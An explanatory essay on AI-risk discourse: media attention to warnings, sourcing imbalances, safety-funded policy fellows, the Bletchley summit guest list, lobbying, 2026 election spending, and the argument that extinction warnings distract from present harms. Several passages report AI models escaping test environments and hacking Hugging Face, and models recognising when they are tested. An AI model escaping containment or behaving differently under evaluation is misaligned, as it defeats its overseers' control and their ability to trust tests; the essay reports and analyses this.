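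A prestigious employer is not enough to get a warning heard, though. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024, but paddo calculated that Coxon's thread got 28 times as many views as Leike's. Each man had worked on the most advanced models and criticised the company he was leaving. The difference is most likely due to timing. Forlini points to the summer's news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. She also mentions growing worry about data centres and jobs, Coxon's confident tone and Hubinger's quick agreement. These are a reporter's judgements, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed, but they fit the gap between Leike and Coxon better than fame or employer does.

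The content of a warning also affects how much attention it gets. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, said that posts like Coxon's and Hubinger's always get huge coverage because they tap "very primal fears". A paper on bias in training data doesn't tap those fears, no matter who writes it.

This makes it hard to say how much race and sex affected the response to Gebru. She was the only woman and the only Black person of the three. She was also the only one whose employer attacked the quality of her work, and the only one who was not warning about extinction. And only she spoke before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a language model. Any of these differences could explain a smaller response, and three cases are too few to separate their effects.

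Whittaker and Mitchell make a slightly better comparison with Hinton, because all three spoke in the same month and had worked for Google. Journalists quoted the two women but asked them about Hinton. Fast Company's first question to Whittaker was what she made of his "big media tour". Hinton had set the agenda, though his scientific fame or the drama of his message could explain this as easily as his sex.

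### Who gets quoted in AI news

Counts of the people journalists quote give broader evidence, but most of these counts are old. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes an earlier study of a sample of AI coverage, in which only 6% of the experts were women and academics appeared less often than experts from industry. The gender split among the reporters was far more even, at about 60 to 40. According to the same review, research on AI news relies heavily on quality newspapers, above all The New York Times, so the 6% figure may not hold for television or local papers.

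Six percent is low even for news coverage. The Global Media Monitoring Project's *Who Makes the News?* (2025) covers 30,049 articles from 94 countries, all from 6 May 2025. Women were 23% of the experts and commentators that day, down slightly from 24% in 2020, according to the project's *GMMP 2025 UK National Report*. Their share is much higher in some science reporting. Women were 45% of the people quoted in Australian science stories from 2018 to 2022, up from 20% in earlier research, according to the Australian National University's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026). These studies used different methods and covered different periods, so comparisons between them are only rough.

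Part of the imbalance in who gets quoted comes from who works in AI research. Gebru recalled complaints that only 14% of the people Google Research hired were women. She also remembered seeing four or five Black people at AI conferences of five to seven thousand. A reporter who quoted AI researchers at random would quote mostly men and very few Black people. But the 6% figure for news coverage is less than half of 14%, which suggests, on rough numbers, that newsrooms made the imbalance worse.

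A speaker's rank matters too. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* recorded the sex, occupation and seniority of sources, and found inequality in the positions of authority from which people spoke as well as in the number of women. There is little evidence from other countries. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) was the first study of how the Brazilian press covers AI, and was designed to identify the people and companies named in 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024.

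These studies barely cover people who use AI at work or do the work behind it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained about this in a November 2026 interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. "I'm shocked at how little worker-manager perspectives come up," he said, adding that it was all "tech people talk". He wanted reporters to look closely at what is happening inside ordinary companies. He thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he fears that the subject leaves no room for anything else, including policies that encourage firms to use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

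His remark about sources is an impression rather than a count, but it is a fair criticism of both sides. Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker, like Hinton, came to public notice as former Google employees. A critic with a doctorate and a famous former employer has much less social capital than Hinton but far more than a content moderator in Nairobi. Even Rolling Stone India's article about ignored warnings quotes five researchers and campaigners at length and no content moderators, although it reports that some moderators in Kenya took home as little as $1.32 an hour for viewing violent and abusive material.

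### A danger that would reach the signatories too

Émile Torres, a philosopher and journalist, offered a different explanation on the day the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement. In HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres argues that elites care about extinction because it would directly affect them, while lesser risks that harm marginalised people "don't get signatures like this". Torres accepts that marginalised groups would also die if AI killed everyone. But Torres says that if governments and donors pour resources into preventing a hypothetical catastrophe, those groups also lose, because everyone goes on ignoring them.

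Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team until Musk bought the company, similarly told Rolling Stone India that people who fear extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems.

People's beliefs about the technology, and whom the organisers asked, explain who signed the statement much better than exposure to the danger does. Extinction would reach everybody equally, yet the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed and no one in Meta's leadership did. Film stars and bankers are in as much danger as computer scientists, but the Center's organisers began with experts and listed AI researchers most prominently.

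Torres has a stronger case about which dangers a given person will sign a warning about. Hinton was as well qualified to judge a paper on language models in 2020 as he was to warn about them in 2023, so expertise cannot explain why he spoke publicly about one danger and stayed silent about the other. He may have spoken because the danger included him, or for the reason he gave, that a takeover would be far worse than bias. Extinction is both the most severe danger and the most widely shared, so a reader cannot tell from a signature which of the two moved the signer. Telling them apart would require comparing support for warnings about a catastrophe that spared the rich with support for warnings about one that did not, and none of the critics offers that comparison.

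Hinton's CNN interview lends some support to the general idea. He thought agreement would be very hard to get on uses of AI such as fighting wars with robots. But on a machine takeover, "we're all in the same boat", so he thought America and China should be able to reach a deal, as they might over nuclear war. Hinton saw the shared danger as a reason for hope. Torres could agree with him about the size of the danger and still object to the pattern, in which powerful people cooperate most readily against threats that also endanger them.

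### Which experts to believe

A simpler reason to listen to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio is their expertise. They are among the most cited scientists in their field, they shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that today's systems depend on, and both warn that AI could escape human control. Readers who cannot judge the technical arguments have to trust somebody, and it is sensible to start with people who understand the technology. Sanders made this case on the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026. He mentioned Hinton's Nobel Prize and argued that a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things.

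The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but denies that working in AI makes anyone a reliable guide to its consequences. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack, which anyone could have read about in the news. Nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his 10% figure. Ball adds that Hinton's claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that drug developers are just as dismayed when Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, predicts that AI could end all disease in about a decade.

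Ball is right that winning a prize in one subject doesn't make someone an authority on another, and that a probability without a method deserves little weight. But he goes too far in suggesting that people who work in AI are worse judges than outsiders, because they have mostly predicted the speed of progress better than the sceptics. Hinton said in 2023 that a machine able to program would find ways around the restrictions people put on it, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Whittaker had dismissed such scenarios as "largely kind of made up" in the same month as Hinton's forecast, and said people could always unplug the servers.

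The escape at OpenAI also supports the critics in one respect. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. People who build models were well placed to foresee that one might get out, but a pretraining researcher has no special training in the management, incentives and regulation that would explain why nobody was watching.

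Gebru's team at Google had looked beyond engineers years earlier, when it set out to hire social scientists. The team read 300 applications by hand so that recruiters would not filter out certain groups of people, and hired two applicants. At DAIR she later recruited labour organisers and refugee advocates, whom she said she could never have hired at a university or a company. Gebru is an engineer herself, with a doctorate in computer vision, but a technical background evidently did not guarantee a hearing for claims about social harm. She says that some Google vice-presidents did not respect her team's expertise, and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which had 128 citations, "ignored too much relevant research".

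Coxon's job makes him a good witness to what he saw at work and what his colleagues believe. He told Mills it is now "just a daily fact" of the job that models recognise when someone is testing them. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, confirmed what Coxon posted about his colleagues' beliefs. But Coxon's job doesn't show that those beliefs are correct, and Forlini complained that he had produced no documents or specific incidents that would help anyone outside the company judge them.

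Hinton was more modest about his expertise than some of the people who quote him. The White House asked for his advice, but when Tapper asked him what regulation should look like, he said he was no expert on that, "just a scientist who suddenly realized" that machines were getting smarter than people.

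## Who takes part when AI rules are made

In May 2023, Hinton had no regulations to suggest, but many other people did. By that autumn, some of them were working in the offices that would write the rules.

People and organizations can use money or standing to influence a law in several ways. A donor can pay a specialist's salary in a senator's office, or support a think tank whose proposals busy legislators borrow. Governments appoint outside advisers and choose whom to invite to summits and hearings. Companies hire lobbyists to argue over the wording of a bill, and anyone rich enough can spend money to elect or defeat the legislators who will vote on it. In 2023 the critics worried mostly about donor-funded salaries and invitations to summits and hearings. By 2026 the rival camps were also spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

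### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main partners in the Senate had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) listed other placements Politico had found, including some at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two congressional committees involved in making AI rules. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

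The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find posts lasting a year or two. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The programme is based on the view that lawmakers were slow to understand social media and gig work and will struggle with newer technologies too, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government.

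Open Philanthropy replied that it took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. This answers the suspicion that a billionaire's staff hand-picked Senate aides. It does less to answer the wider complaint, because a funder that has chosen the training organisation has little need to choose the trainees. The offices also had to want the fellows, but free expert help is appealing to an office that can't afford to hire experts.

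It is harder to say how much the fellows influenced policy. A fellow can suggest witnesses, summarise research and comment on drafts, but Lazzaro cites no clause of any bill that a fellow wrote or altered. The longer-term effect may come through careers, since a grant that pays for two years may lead to a much longer career in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a donor adviser's recommendation of the programme, states that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service.

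People in Washington disagreed about whether effective altruism's influence on policy was sinister. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico that funders linked to the movement were carrying out "an epic infiltration" of policy circles. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into" the subject, and that anyone who thought the officials were dupes was wrong. Beall's company, Gladstone AI, takes no philanthropic money, but it sells AI training and testing to the government, which gives it a reason to want officials to care about risk. Marek Posard, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with many ties to the movement, called the movement's philosophical debates a distraction and said there were "very real problems today".

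At the same time, several new think tanks opened within a few months, most of them with links to effective altruism, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance, funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. The AI Policy Institute, whose founder had tried to distance himself from effective altruism, was two months old and already claimed meetings with two dozen lawmakers. Anonymous donors from technology and finance had paid for its launch, and several news outlets had reported its polls.

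These groups asked for restrictions such as limits on the development of advanced models and tighter controls on chip exports to China. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have little reason to fund that. But new organisations got into lawmakers' offices quickly, which supports the critics' claim about access. Few unions or tenants' groups could have afforded to do the same.

Laurie Clarke's Politico article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" made a similar case about Britain. Sunak, then prime minister, had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety and was about to host the first international summit on the subject. Matt Clifford, who ran Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in start-ups, was one of the leading figures in planning the summit. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, later cited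 the article as evidence that extinction warnings had pushed other harms off the policy agenda.

### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Clifford said only about 100 people would attend, partly because the venue was small and partly to keep the discussion focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals publicly complained about who had been invited.

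*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) helped to publicise the open letter to Sunak from the campaign group Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Amnesty International, Liberty and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, were among those who signed it. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted it to deal with people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and people targeted by biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Kate Bell of the TUC, whose 48 unions had 5.5 million members, objected to leaving AI's future to "tech bros and politicians"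 alone.

The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 national governments and seven multilateral organisations. It includes no trade unions, so the representatives of 5.5 million British workers were absent. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy attended, as did two organisations it helped to fund, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

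The signatories' claim that large technology companies dominated the event had less support. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry bodies and classed 18 of them as larger, established firms. The guest list also included critics of the industry, among them AI Now, which had signed the letter; the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI; and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The AI ethics community was present at Bletchley, at least through its professional researchers, but the summit lacked people who could speak for workers through election or membership rather than expertise.

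The number of organisations present doesn't show who had influence, because the government had chosen the subject before anyone arrived. Sunak defended that choice, telling people, Computer Weekly reported, that extinction was not something they needed to "be losing sleep over right now" but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it happened. That is a reasonable case for holding one meeting about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't explain why a union could not attend, since workers have as much to lose in a catastrophe as anyone else.

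Later hosts moved the subject away from safety. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. A new title might allow more discussion of jobs and inequality, or simply more promotion by companies with products to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that unions can take part.

Canada offers firmer evidence of how far government interest had moved. A member of its AI strategy task force wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of the 30 members focused on safety, while everyone else was there "to talk growth". The writer saw the same pattern around the world. If that is right, people worried about extinction were losing their place in policy discussions by 2026, and industry was gaining the most. AI Now's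 researchers note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but within fifteen months was lobbying against what they regard as a minor safety provision.

### What 17 interviews found about industry influence

Much of this influence happens in private meetings, so researchers often have to rely on what insiders tell them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts, who were promised anonymity. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from think tanks, a foundation and an advocacy group. Four of the interviews were with Europeans.

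The interviewer first asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted from it. Each expert then saw a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews):** for example, holding workshops for policymakers on which harms matter most.
- **Advocacy (13):** lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings.
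- **Academic capture (10):** influencing researchers, through funding or access to computers, who then influence policymakers.
- **Information management (9):** deciding what officials get to learn about the technology.

Seven experts also mentioned status. They thought some politicians adopt technology executives' opinions because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO". This is a form of social capital, and it supports the critics' general account of why certain people are heard.

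But these experts worried most about agenda-setting that had little to do with extinction. Their examples included claims that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, that AI developers are too important to the economy to interfere with, and that more safety means less innovation. One AI ethics researcher complained that constant attention to text and image generators left police, military and surveillance uses out of the discussion. Executives who opposed regulation also told policymakers that people who really build AI are not afraid of it, which is nearly the opposite of an extinction warning.

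Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" broadly, to include companies keeping rules weak as well as getting rules that burden their rivals. Most of the experts in their study feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. Most did not think anyone had captured American AI policy yet.

There are reasons to be cautious about these counts. The researchers found people through lists, web searches and personal referrals, so the 17 interviews are not a representative sample. Showing everyone the same table probably prompted some answers that people would not have volunteered. Nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI took part, so the companies had no chance to dispute the stories about them. The interviews also record experts' beliefs about influence, which could be mistaken even where the experts agree.

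In their interview study, Wei and colleagues examined the influence of companies but not of philanthropic funders, so their results don't show whether Open Philanthropy had more or less sway than Google. They did the work at RAND, with money from RAND's donors. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, has long-standing ties to effective altruism and until the end of 2023 sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, according to VentureBeat. There is no sign that the funding or these ties affected the results, but leaving out philanthropy avoided a subject that could have been awkward for RAND.

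Lobbying records support the experts' view of the scale of industry's effort. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered that year were with industry. Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That sum covers every subject they lobby on, from taxes to privacy, but is still more than twenty times Horizon's starting grant.

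Companies have also helped to fund congressional staff, the practice that made Open Philanthropy notorious. Wei and colleagues cite an article from later in 2023 in which Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund key staff in the AI debate. They also report that a senior aide to Schumer left for a policy job at Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums.

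Only four experts thought political donations were already an important channel. One pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. This expert said many elected officials had understood the announcement as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

### Election money in 2026

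The firm's founders kept their promise in 2025, when they helped start Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The network launched with more than $100 million behind it, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* lists Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among the donors.

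The safety side also raised money, much of it from an AI company. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) used federal filings up to 6 November to sort the committees by what they believe and who funds them.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost three competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one other Florida race |
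| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

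Gage found that pro-industry committees had spent $27.9 million for or against candidates, while the two groups of committees that favour stronger rules had spent $44.4 million. Reporters often quote a much larger figure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI committees at $250 million, but about $170 million of that was crypto money.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Brad Carson, who helps to lead the group, said "We showed our might." The results don't support that much confidence. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and party explains the record better than AI policy does. Leading the Future's three losing candidates in competitive races were all Republicans. In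 Florida's 25th district, it backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican supported by Public First. Most of the other Republicans Public First supported also lost. The two committees in the last row of the table count eleven wins out of eleven, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they beat ten people. Nearly all of them were Republicans.

White gives another reason to distrust such records. A committee can build a good one by spending a little on candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto network, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

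Election money can affect laws even when it doesn't decide elections, because legislators may avoid a fight with a group that could spend millions against them. That fear depends on the group's reputation, and Leading the Future's has suffered. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's committees. He thinks the Democratic majorities have made strong AI legislation much more likely, even though President Trump would have to sign it. His prediction should be given modest weight, because he made it the morning after the election and writes for Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the AI safety field. But his reasoning about fear is sound, and White makes the same point about crypto.

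### Are the safety funders now the weaker side?

People in the AI safety community can reply to the critics that they had some access for a year or two and now face much richer opponents who want fewer rules. They did have access, through fellows in Senate offices and a grantmaker's seat at the Bletchley summit, and most groups concerned with present harms had nothing comparable.

The second half is true of the opponents' total resources and their lobbying. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could keep funding election campaigns for decades, and the companies' lobbyists work every year, whether or not there is a vote. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. By 2025 the safety funders also had an opponent in the Trump administration. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, attacked Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy.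 The organisation told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognised. Sacks made a version of the critics' complaint about billionaires' money, but he wanted less regulation and most of the critics want more.

In the 2026 campaign, however, supporters of stronger rules spent more on candidates than the industry's committees did. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, while Anthropic's gift alone exceeded everything the industry's side had spent on candidates by early November. Anthropic, one of the most valuable AI companies in the world, was funding the safety side and OpenAI's president was funding the other, so it would be misleading to describe this as a contest between AI companies and a poor safety movement.

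Since Bletchley, unions have gained a way to hurt candidates who ignore them, which an open letter did not give them in 2023. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors gave money to Guardrails Alliance, a committee whose declared goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". But campaigning against a legislator is different from helping to write a bill, and the unions share the committee with employees of the AI industry.

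Groups that work on civil rights and biased decisions have gained less. Gage found that the AI ethics community had influence over policy but spent nothing on candidates in 2026. The community still depends on legislators and officials to invite it.

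## The argument that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Groups that work on biased decisions and labour conditions have had less private money and fewer contacts in government than the people who warn about extinction. According to the distraction hypothesis, the warnings themselves widen this gap. Judging that claim requires some idea of which harms the critics mean and whether more attention would have prevented them.

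### Data workers and a false match

AI models depend on people who label their training examples and filter out the worst material. Before a model can learn to write an autopsy report, for instance, workers have to sort and annotate thousands of examples, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report.

Much of the evidence about this work comes from Kenya. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators who screened material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. One, a former university science teacher, worked at Sama, a San Francisco company that did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama's Kenyan arm for 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation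 claims*). One accuses the companies of intimidating workers and sacking those who would not comply. The suit is about social media rather than AI training, but people who filter violent material for a chatbot probably see similar material.

More recent reports suggest that conditions have not improved much. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, found underpaid workers training the big companies' models. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported that Kenyans were still badly paid for work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, though they now had their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers describe low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and a lack of mental health protection. A union has an interest in publicising bad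 conditions, but these complaints are similar to the Kenyan ones. In October 2026, the Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* was still calling on multinational companies to protect data workers and take responsibility for their wellbeing.

The second case is face recognition, which police use to compare a suspect's picture with a collection of known faces. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She spent six months in jail because of a false match. She is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that her complaint alleges police treated the match as probable cause, the legal ground for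 an arrest, without corroborating evidence.

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky on suspicion of cheque fraud after a similar mistake in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

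A false match can seriously harm anyone. Bias in the strict sense means that a system treats one group worse than another, and showing it takes a comparison between groups, which a dozen arrests can't provide. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a preliminary comparison from medicine, in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on the patient's race or sex.

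### The argument in four premises

Critics rarely write the distraction argument out in full. It needs something like these premises:

1. Attention and money for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Extinction warnings take a large share of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. Present harms deserve priority, because they are certain, because they are unjust, or because people have the power to fix them now.

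The first three claims are factual. The third doesn't follow from the other two, since warnings might increase the total attention to AI. The fourth is a moral claim. A critic who puts present harms first because they are certain should reconsider if extinction starts to look more likely, but one who does so because those harms are unjust may not have to.

### How four groups of critics make the case

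Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute DAIR, and Emily Bender rely mostly on the certainty of present harms. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by software that manages workers, and labelling work that is "repetitive and often traumatic". It contrasts these with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". If the danger is imaginary, the fourth premise needs hardly any defence.

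Hanna and Bender spend much of their essay on the quality of AI research because, they argue, companies publish papers nobody can check, people worried about extinction cite those papers, and regulators end up looking at imaginary scenarios. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but outsiders could not test this because OpenAI would not describe the data.

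Their complaint about secrecy is fair. But an argument from certainty depends on what AI can do, and they were writing about the systems of 2023. They compared language models to Magic 8 Balls and said the models could not reason. That description is badly out of date, and the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 have made it much harder to call loss of control a fantasy. Bender has not changed her position. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from labour exploitation and environmental damage, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

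The journal *Nature* relied more on the second premise in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise its two complaints. The first was that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion while other people are left out. The second complaint is about who speaks, so it could be true even if present harms lost no coverage.

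Jecker and her four co-authors, who work mainly in bioethics, base their argument on injustice. Most people in the technology industry don't need to worry about losing a job or a bank loan to "a sexist or ableist algorithm", Jecker said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. The people who do need to worry often have little say in how the systems are built, and some are missing from the data. According to 2018 figures that Jecker and her colleagues cite, an average American household can produce a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, produced none.

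In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues also suggest how the third premise could be true even if newspapers had unlimited space. They describe a problem of contrast: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" On this view, someone could read more about bias than ever and still care about it less. Experiments such as those in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* can test this.

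Jecker and colleagues want people to take extinction seriously alongside other dangers, and they think it inconsistent to halt AI over extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant microbes. One of their arguments against longtermism is less convincing. They argue that if AI ends humanity, the people who never exist as a result are not wronged. Philosophers disagree about that, and a person can share Coxon's fear about this decade without having any view about future generations.

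In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement on the day it was released. They argue that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depends on an unpredictable scientific advance, they say, then other risks from AI are more urgent, and "we can mitigate these risks now". They also doubt that a society that neglects its present risks would manage future ones well. They accept extreme risks as part of the conversation, as long as those risks do not dominate it.

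This is the most moderate of the four arguments and the hardest to reject, because it would still hold if extinction turned out to be a real possibility. Its weak point is timing. Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off. By 2026 Hubinger was giving odds for the next decade, and the heads of several leading companies had endorsed slower development, a small step towards shutting down the data centres. Urgency also depends on how long preparation takes. If a danger is ten years away and the institutions to deal with it would take ten years to build, the work has to start now.

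### Losing share without losing stories

People arguing about the second and third premises often confuse two quantities. In this invented example, newspapers cover AI's dangers in two consecutive years, and every story is about either extinction or present harms.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 100 | 300 |
| Stories on extinction | 10 | 90 |
| Stories on present harms | 90 | 210 |
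| Present harms as a share of coverage | 90% | 70% |

A critic can correctly say that present harms' share of coverage fell by 20 percentage points, and that the number of stories on extinction grew ninefold while the number on present harms less than tripled. A signatory of a risk statement can reply, also correctly, that newspapers published 120 more stories on present harms than the year before.

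But neither has addressed the third premise, which compares the second year with what would have happened without the extinction warnings. Perhaps editors would still have published 300 stories in the old proportions. Then 270 would have been about present harms, and the warnings reduced that number by 60. Perhaps the 90 extinction stories were extra, and the warnings displaced no stories about present harms. Or perhaps alarm about extinction got editors interested in AI generally, and without it they would have published only 150 stories on present harms, so the warnings added 60. The published stories are the same in all three cases, so counting them cannot settle the matter by itself.

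Losing a share of attention is more serious when total attention can't grow. If a legislative committee holds ten hearings on AI each year and divides them in the same proportions, the number on present harms falls from nine to seven. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers. The public can read more about AI than it did last year, but a researcher who takes up a new subject usually has to drop an old one.

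### Do the warnings cause the problem?

Swoboda and colleagues give a different version of the argument, in which extinction warnings distract people through four effects: the warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, help companies turn public debate towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues then ask whether each effect is real, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

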